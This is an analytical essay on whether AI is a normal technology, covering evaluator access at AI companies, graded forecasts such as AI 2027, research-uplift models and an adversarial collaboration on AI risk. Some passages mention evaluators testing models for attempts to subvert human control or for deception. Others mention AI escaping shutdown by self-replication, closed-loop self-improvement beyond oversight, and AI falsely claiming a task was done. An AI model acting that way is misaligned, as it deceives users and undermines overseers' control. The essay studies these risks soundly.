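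Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to the pledge. On 15 October, the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people have company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may publish without approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and that METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

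Most of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research took place before that access began. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR could still estimate how much AI sped up the research, which the disclosures required by law do not show.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's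 largest reinforcement-learning run and test its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who are not on an approved list, and it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen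 its relationships with the evaluators.

The subjects of OpenAI's assessments are a bigger limitation than the Slack messages for detecting a departure from the course of a normal technology. All four assessments concern how models behave and whether safeguards work, and no announced assignment is to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI later took a more useful step by releasing data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so such data can help outsiders track progress.

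Evaluators would also need to measure the pace of research continuously. If it tripled, a company would make more than seven months of ordinary progress during an 11-week assessment, and a year's worth during Apollo's four-month pilot.

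## What each side has said in advance would count

A forecast can prove its author wrong only if it specifies something to observe, the level it must reach and a deadline. The author should also say what they will conclude if the forecast fails, because otherwise they can postpone the deadline. "AI agents will approve half of all mortgages by 2030, or I'll accept that diffusion is slow" meets all four conditions. Most published commitments about whether AI is a normal technology lack at least one of them.

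### When Narayanan and Kapoor would concede

Proponents of the normal-technology view made their firmest commitment in Asterisk, where they said that strong AGI developed and deployed by about 2035 would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. A system that stayed in the laboratory would not meet this condition.

The threshold for AGI is the weak point. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that the concept is so imprecise that people may not know whether somebody has built AGI, even afterwards. The joint statement's definition of strong AGI helps somewhat. The statement also contains a more easily checked forecast that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

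Their concession about recursive self-improvement is much vaguer, made in a footnote with no threshold or date. In the main text they argue that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the outside bottlenecks would remain. They also wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. If METR is right about how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's research, that judgment looks doubtful, whether or not the rest of their thesis holds.

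Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, huge amounts of computation don't give a machine the decisive advantage in forecasting that they do in chess. Neither prediction has a date, and "meaningfully" is vague, but researchers could run the comparison in any year. The persuasion prediction covers only acts against people's own interests, so an AI that raised more money for charity than a professional fundraiser would not clearly refute it, because donors may be glad to give.

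They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that identifies when agents cross the thresholds for transforming particular fields, though the plan included no numbers. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. If agents crossed one and little changed for years, that would support their account of slow adaptation, while rapid change would count against it.

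By 2026, Narayanan had said more clearly what would not change his mind. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much research its AI leads, he predicted that even fully automating the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity. He expects people to keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He cited as a precedent software teams that use AI to write almost all their code. These teams ship somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

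He made an exception for what he called "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without enough points for people to oversee it. He wrote that in this case, the balance that keeps people in control could break. This exception is more specific than the 2025 footnote, though it concerns control more than economic growth.

He also argues that scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, while gains in individual productivity are obvious at once. That caution is reasonable, but it makes a test harder, because he could discount almost any measurement of faster AI research made at the time.

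Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to people in the industry. Market indicators would become a test if someone named the market price that would change their own mind.

### Whether a near-tautology can be tested

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim and say that many readers find it almost tautological. If no observation could contradict it, we would learn nothing about AI from it. But the thesis combines claims of different kinds.

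One claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which is close to true by definition. Another is the causal claim that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so better design cannot remove them. This claim could be false. The forecast that transformation will take decades follows only if those outside limits are strong and slow to change.

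They say that the core of the thesis is its causal account, not any specific impact. A causal claim can be tested without predicting when something will happen, just as doctors can test whether smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Suppose two states let the same AI system prescribe drugs, but one requires a doctor to sign every prescription. If the signature is the bottleneck, a much better model should change little in that state. If prescriptions rose just as fast in both states after the model improved, the bottleneck must have been the model.

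The normal-technology thesis is testable, but one failed forecast would not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. They offer no dated scenarios because, they argue, such forecasting makes sense only within the opposing worldview. When *AI 2027* asks what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will be pretty much like 2025.

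That defence is reasonable for 2045 but less convincing for 2030, because "decades" implies limits on what can happen by then. They could, for instance, name the share of working hours that AI would have to assist by 2030 to make them doubt their account of diffusion.

### How the forecasts in *AI 2027* have fared

*AI 2027* gives many dates, but by the time it was published in April 2025, they were earlier than its authors' medians. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. At publication, the medians for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. If 2027 passes without strong AGI, they can therefore consistently say that the scenario was faster than they expected.

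They have graded themselves in public. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. These are some of the results up to the end of 2025:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
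| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario starts in April 2025, and its takeoff begins 21 months later, around January 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months, in about December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the AI Futures Project moved the start of the takeoff to mid-2028.

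The 65% is averaged by category because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power and would otherwise dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Other forecasters made similar errors in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of people who followed AI closely. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

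Steve Newman, who writes for Second Thoughts, objected that the average hid the score of only 17% for research uplift, which he considered the most important result because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mostly because they had overestimated the starting point, the uplift in early 2025. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

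For example, using invented numbers, suppose the authors thought uplift was 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted 1.60 by December. They now think it rose from 1.05 to 1.35. That rise of 0.30 matches their prediction, but measured from the old starting point, uplift has risen by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted rise.

The reply is fair about the speed of change, but Newman still has a point about the schedule. The AI Futures Project's estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about what it had originally forecast for early 2025, so by its own account uplift was about eight months late. It also acknowledged great uncertainty about the absolute level of uplift.

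In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. The new grade is not quite comparable with the old one because it left out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The largest remaining error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

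Their qualitative forecasts for mid-2026 also did poorly. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together in a national effort, and the leading American company can protect itself from criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The authors thought China had probably not brought its companies together. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level of security, since neither was yet secure against its own AI agents.

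The grading post also named figures to watch for the end of 2026. By early December, they stood roughly like this:

| Measure | Scenario, end of 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Passed: Anthropic was above $65 billion in July |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Close: Anthropic was worth over $2 trillion |
| Length of coding task completed 80% of the time | Three working weeks, or about a year | Behind: recent models manage about a week |
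| Research uplift from AI | 1.9 | Probably passed, if METR's estimate is right |

The time horizon has two targets, three weeks and a working year, because the authors' old and new models give different horizons for the same scenario. The longer target is about 17 times the shorter, so a result of two months would be ahead of schedule on one and far behind on the other.

A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection to this kind of grading. He argued that *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a massive discontinuity, and that being right about the first does not make the second true. He is right that a good grade for 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms extrapolated trends. The exception is research uplift, because it is supposed to cause the discontinuity.

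The authors have not named a grade at which they would abandon the scenario's mechanism. They estimate how fast events are moving through the scenario and shift their dates to match, unless events take a different course. They also expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project now focuses much of its forecasting on an earlier milestone, the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues define it as AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They use time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to estimate its date.

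They originally used only METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Revenue has a similar problem. It has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, but they still have to guess how much a company would earn when it reached the milestone.

They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

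months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. That requires log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
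| Present uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.2, the upper figure from METR's trial | May 2029 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Unlike a time horizon, the final uplift has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds only four months, whereas the disagreement about present uplift moves the date by 20 months. The forecast therefore relies on present uplift, which programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged in their own work. The forecasters note that the reported trend is still informative if employees exaggerate by a constant amount.

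Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain inputs to each method himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have unknowingly favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

### Medians that moved in both directions

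The forecasts have changed repeatedly and refer to different milestones. In the table below, a "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
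| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's forecast for the automated coder moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's in April. Forecasters aren't at fault for revising their forecasts, and these revisions followed evidence in both directions, but anyone who wants to hold them to a forecast has to specify which version.

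METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the fastest of their model's forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

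They deserve credit for publishing that 4%, but when a rough measurement gives a result that was very unlikely under a model, either the measurement or the model may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 instead of 2, and if AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Several of the new forecasts simply take 1.7 as given. The model's median date for a superhuman researcher becomes February 2027 if the speedup in November is assumed to be 1.7, and later if the speedup in May is also assumed to be 1.2. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid-2028.

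Others drew weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee, describes sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who objected to Anthropic's redactions or attributed its progress to rapidly growing spending on computing power.

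On the sceptical side, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This threshold is more useful than a general doubt because later measurements of the loop can be compared with it. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

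### Newman's signs of a fast path

In January 2025, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* listed signs that outsiders would see if AGI were only a few years away. It defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including new jobs. Newman expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Few of the signs have numerical thresholds, so the verdicts below involve judgment.

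| Sign | Verdict by early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves, including on questions without clear answers | Partly | Models solved FrontierMath's hardest tier but remained poor judges of philosophical arguments |
| AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat | Partly | The best agent completed 16% of freelance projects |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | Not shown | Unaided agents failed more than half of OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours |
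| Agents spread widely | Partly | 40% of large organisations were scaling them, but only 22% of smaller ones |
| People use AI for long tasks | Yes, in programming | Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour their users worked |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters by adapting itself to the job | No | Most firms that gained much from AI had redesigned their work around it |
| A larger model brings a broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Late | Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in early 2026 |
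| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Yes | AI companies' commitments reached hundreds of billions of dollars |
| At least one fundamental breakthrough a year | Not shown | Epoch AI's index rose steadily after reasoning models arrived |

Two signs have appeared, four have appeared partly or late, and three have not clearly appeared, which is well short of "more or less all". The evidence on the first sign is especially uneven. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. If the proof holds up, it goes far beyond anything Newman asked for in mathematics, but the same newsletter calls AI remarkably bad at writing.

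Newman had written that slow, unreliable progress on several signs would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent. He allowed two exceptions. AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weaknesses, and slow adoption in the wider economy would not matter much if it did not hold back AI development. The second exception covers the failure to spread beyond early adopters but not the lack of a visible breakthrough, though companies could be keeping one secret.

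Newman left the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, off the public list because he doubted outsiders would be able to see it. METR's access to Anthropic has since made it partly visible, and it seems to fit a fast path better than most of the public signs do. But Newman's slow scenario, in which AI has no earth-shaking effect by 2035, also has AI speeding up researchers' work by a factor of two, so a twofold speedup doesn't show which of his paths the world is on. Further acceleration would be much stronger evidence against the slow one.

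### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Observable | Threshold | Date | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor on strong AGI | AI developed and deployed | Does virtually everything top humans can | About 2035 | Their view has failed or is no longer useful |
| Narayanan and Kapoor on self-improvement | AI systems improving AI | None | None | Their thesis is more likely wrong |
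| Narayanan and Kapoor on forecasting | AI against trained human teams | "Meaningfully" better | None | None |
| Narayanan on automated tasks | Tasks that AI completes in cognitive jobs | 100% in most jobs | None | None, if a discontinuity follows |
| Naam on the feedback loop | Strength of AI's contribution to AI research | 5 to 10 times his estimate | None | The loop could sustain itself |
| AI Futures Project's markers | Revenue, valuation, horizon and uplift | Numbers for each | End of 2026 | Dates move earlier or later |
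| Lifland and colleagues on AI researchers | Whether a company would choose AI over the best human researchers | It would | 2027 | None |
| Newman's list | Nine public signs | "More or less all" | End of 2026 | AGI is not near if several signs are slow |

Only three of these commitments have something in every column. The thresholds for strong AGI and for Newman's list are imprecise. The AI Futures Project's markers have numbers, but missing them would only change its forecast dates. The normal-technology side has said more clearly what would prove it wrong, but that may not be testable until 2035. *AI 2027* offers far more numbers to check, but it doesn't say which results would be grounds for abandoning the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by automated research.

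Such lists would be more informative if they paired easier and harder tasks and gave a probability for each. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this for five fields, including logistics, video and mathematics. In each field, it gives AI about an 80% chance of accomplishing an easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of accomplishing a harder one. Progress will have been faster than the author expected if AI accomplishes most of the harder tasks, and slower if it fails at most of the easier ones. Neither camp has published paired forecasts like these about diffusion.

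### Conflicting forecasts for 2027

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptic's list, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, greatly speed up software projects, or have taken large numbers of jobs outside a few fields. It also rejects the idea from *AI 2027* that by July 2027 a team could make a game of 2025 quality in one month.

The two sides barely disagreed about the list when it appeared. In the discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an *AI 2027* author replied that he agreed with most of it in the median case. He had considered the *AI 2027* scenario faster than about 80% of the futures he thought possible. Since November 2026, however, he and his colleagues have expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which the sceptic's first prediction rules out.

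Anthropic's automation chart may provide an earlier test, because both sides have drawn conclusions from it. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated its trend to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan expects no sudden change even as the share of research that AI leads approaches 100%. If that share passed 90% while Anthropic's research still ran at about twice its old pace, his reading of the chart would have been right. If research ran at five or ten times the old pace, software engineering would have been a poor precedent for AI research.

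The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would be much more informative than its absence. Suppose people who expect a discontinuous transition give it a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while people who see AI as a normal technology give it 2%. The 60% stands in for "likely", and the 2% is a guess because Narayanan and Kapoor have given no figure. An observer who initially gave a discontinuous transition a 20% chance would raise that to about 88% if the researcher arrived by then, and lower it to about 9% if it did not.

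A deliberate slowdown could prevent this test. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but its forecasters campaign for AI companies to pause or slow down. If the companies did so in 2027, the absence of a superhuman researcher would be little evidence for or against either view. Observers would have to judge by whether research had kept accelerating until the slowdown began.

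## Why near-term observations often fit both views

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* attended CSET's workshop on automated research and looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who belongs to neither camp, joined them. After two days they had found none, which surprised them because they disagree so much about the long-term future.

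Carlini then drafted a joint essay with both camps, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The essay contains several predictions that can be compared with events a year later.

| Shared prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, a single AI system may match or beat experts on nearly every current test, including all versions of ARC-AGI | On schedule or early: GPT-6 Astra has nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-3, at least with OpenAI's own tools |
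| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Open |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Strained by one camp's newer forecasts |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not independently discover new science | Holding for jobs, strained for science |

The flight prediction concerns rare but spectacular errors. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book a flight to London instead of Paris. Both camps thought AI might still book the wrong city in 2029 and then claim to have completed the task. But they said only that such failures would not surprise them much, so reliable AI in 2029 would not prove either camp wrong.

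The prediction about science is in doubt because an unreleased OpenAI model wrote hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in 2026. Whether the manuscripts count against it depends on how much people guided the model and whether mathematics is a science.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the upper end of Lifland and colleagues' forecast gave AI that could automate all white-collar work a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, which contradicts the shared prediction. Much of the near-term agreement therefore depended on forecasts that one camp has since changed.

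The essay also called for measurements that would show in advance which future is coming, and the two camps said they were working on some together.

### The paths separate late

Both camps wrote in Asterisk that, until strong AGI arrived, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, but not dramatically. They did not say how large a speedup would count as dramatic, so METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is compatible with both views.

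In a simple example, AI takes over another tenth of research work every three months and does its share almost instantly. This could continue until people have nothing left to do, or it could stop at half because the rest needs human judgment. The two paths would look identical until AI was doing half the work.

| Months | Pace of research if automation continues | Pace if it stops at half |
|---|---|---|
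| 6 | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 15 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 18 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 21 | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 24 | 5 times | 2 times |
| 27 | 10 times | 2 times |

For the first 15 months, even a perfect measurement of the pace could not tell the paths apart, just as early data cannot distinguish adoption curves that start alike and level off at different heights. Real measurements are rough. With as much uncertainty as METR's estimate for Anthropic, observers might not be sure which path they were on until month 24, when AI would be six months from doing all the research.

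Newman's scenarios in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* overlap in the same way. In his slow scenario, AI achieves increasingly impressive results in mathematics and on AI research tests, but mostly on self-contained problems with clear answers. Companies make fortunes and some job markets suffer, but by 2035 the world has not changed drastically. His fast scenario includes a period in which AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding while people still set the research agenda. The mix of brilliant mathematics and poor judgment that models roughly showed in late 2026 could be a lasting condition, as in the slow scenario, or a passing stage, as in the fast one.

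### Ready explanations for contrary evidence

Toner and colleagues concluded from the CSET workshop that new data might not settle the dispute. Even after evidence against its view, each side can use its assumptions to explain why events will return to the course it expects.

The main example is computer use, where leading models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expect fast progress blame the poor software connecting the model to the computer, and think performance will catch up quickly once engineers improve that software.

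Both views can explain why AI is taking over a growing share of research tasks. People who expect fast progress argue that each automated task helps to automate the next. Their opponents answer that companies start with the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those only means reaching the harder tasks sooner. If nobody has yet encountered a major bottleneck, there may be none, or one may be just ahead.

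Both replies are reasonable, but they also imply predictions. If poor software is the problem, engineers can improve it and see whether the same model does better. If companies automate the easiest tasks first, AI's share of the work should grow more slowly as the easy tasks run out. The CSET finding comes from a day-and-a-half discussion, not from an experiment that showed people new data. It is good evidence of how the two sides argued in 2025, but it does not show that no data could settle the disagreement.

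Newman accepts regulation as an excuse for slow adoption but is warier of inertia, because a flexible AI system would adapt to a firm's existing habits, as a new employee does. If firms fail to adopt AI mainly because changing their routines is too much trouble, that is some evidence that AI is still inflexible.

### Why ten signs can be worth only two

A stronger AI model can raise test scores, time horizons, revenue, investment and AI's share of code at once, so treating these as five separate confirmations would count the same model five times. For example, revenue has risen in step with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so revenue adds little information for an observer who already knows the index.

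A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation matters. If n signs are equally informative and every pair has the same correlation ρ, together they are worth this many independent signs:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Correlation between signs matters only if it remains when we assume that one of the views is true. For example, even if AI is spreading gradually, a year of unusually high test scores may also bring unusually high revenue. The table shows how much ten signs together would raise the odds of a discontinuous transition if each alone would double them.

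| Correlation | Equivalent number of independent signs | Factor by which all ten multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten signs provide as much evidence as 1.82 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than two independent ones would. An eleventh sign of the same kind would raise the total only to 1.83, but one with an unrelated cause would raise it to 2.82. Another benchmark would therefore add almost nothing, while a measure that does not automatically improve with each new model, such as how often hospitals let AI act without review, could add a lot.

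### An organised search for decisive questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a more systematic search for informative observations in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The subject was whether AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100, not how fast AI would spread.

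Eleven of the project's 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events. The other 11 were concerned about AI and mostly worked on AI safety or related research. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

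The organisers and participants suggested about 250 informative events, most of which could be checked by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and developed four of them for forecasts that took about an hour. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers used these answers to calculate how much each question should reduce the disagreement on average.

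The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Knowing whether US economic growth would average at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 had no value for the median participant in either group.

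Actual discussion did little more to narrow the gap. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

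Slight convergence is also common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the pessimistic result leaves out

A sign can help an outsider decide which group to trust even if it barely narrows the disagreement between them. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar organisation would find the dangerous abilities, while the sceptics gave 1%. If such an organisation did find them, an outsider would have good reason to trust the concerned group more. But the sceptics would raise their own estimate of a catastrophe only to 1%, and the concerned group's estimate would stay at 25%. The 5% figure measures only how much closer the participants' estimates would become,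 so it doesn't show how much an outsider could learn.

Arithmetic also partly explains why the expected changes are small. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently believe that there is more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate above 1% later. Rare events could still have a large effect, but averages over all possible outcomes hide them. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters, the second deadlier than the first, but the sceptics gave this only about a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030.

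The groups' economic forecasts support the idea that their disagreement grows with time. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that US growth would average at least 4% until 2030, compared with the sceptics' 10%, a ratio of 2.5. For a year of growth above 15% before 2070, the concerned group gave 43% and the sceptics 2%, a ratio of more than 20. Extreme growth would therefore be much better evidence of which group is right than moderately fast growth, but it might come decades later.

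Other early results would distinguish the two groups even less. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's estimate, and neither group thought that success would change its view of the risk much. If AI's mathematical results in 2026 meet the terms of that question, AI has done something both groups thought unlikely, but their disagreement about the risk remains.

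The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* acknowledges two further limits. Other people might find better questions, and the organisers did not know how strongly the answers were correlated. They did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising events happened together, so the small effect of one question does not show how large the combined effect of ten would be.

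Past accuracy does not show which forecasters are better either. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, and 38 of its questions had been settled by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

The study is fairly strong evidence that informed opponents rarely persuade each other, but weaker evidence about the dispute over normal technology, because a forecast for 2100 leaves 70 years after 2030 for events to change course. A discontinuous transition within the next decade should produce distinctive signs well before 2100.

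### Signs that would separate the views

The table rates each sign by how much more likely it is under one view than under the other. The ratings are judgments, since the two camps have not published probabilities for most of these events.

| Sign | If a discontinuous transition is coming | If AI is a normal technology | Power to discriminate | Who could measure it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on existing tests | Likely | Likely | Very low | Anyone with access to the models |
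| More firms use AI | Likely | Likely | Very low | Statistical agencies |
| AI research runs at twice its old pace | Likely | Possible, followed by a plateau | Low | Evaluators inside companies |
| Organisations in many sectors let AI make irreversible, high-stakes decisions that nobody reviews | Likely | Unlikely | Fairly high | AI companies, in part, from usage logs |
| Research keeps accelerating without extra computing power | Likely | Very unlikely | High | AI companies, or evaluators with deep access |
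| AI takes over new kinds of work as fast as they appear | Likely near strong AGI | Very unlikely for decades | High | Employers with detailed task records |
| AI built for AI research learns other fields from little data | Likely | Unlikely | High | Evaluators, with new tests |
| National output grows several times as fast as usual | Likely, but late | Extremely unlikely | Very high | Statistical agencies, within a year |

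The most informative early sign would be research that keeps accelerating with a constant amount of computing power. A company could give one research group a fixed number of chips and record how long the group takes to halve the computing needed for a set result, then to halve it again, and so on. If successive halvings took 12, 8 and then 5 months, extra chips could not explain the acceleration. If they took 12, 6, 6 and 6 months, AI would have given research a single boost before something else began to limit it. The group would have to avoid borrowing methods from colleagues with more chips, because those extra chips would then indirectly speed up its work. One lucky discovery could shorten a single interval, so the company would need to observe several.

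METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest public evidence so far. But it compares only one recent period with one earlier period, so it cannot be used to distinguish a single boost from continuing acceleration. It also does not hold the computing power for experiments constant.

A single employer could measure how fast AI takes over new work by listing the new kinds of task its staff began each year and checking 12 months later whether people or AI were doing them. Suppose people still did 80 of 100 tasks from the first year's list, but only 30 of 100 from the next year's. If the same happened across many occupations, gradual diffusion would be hard to defend.

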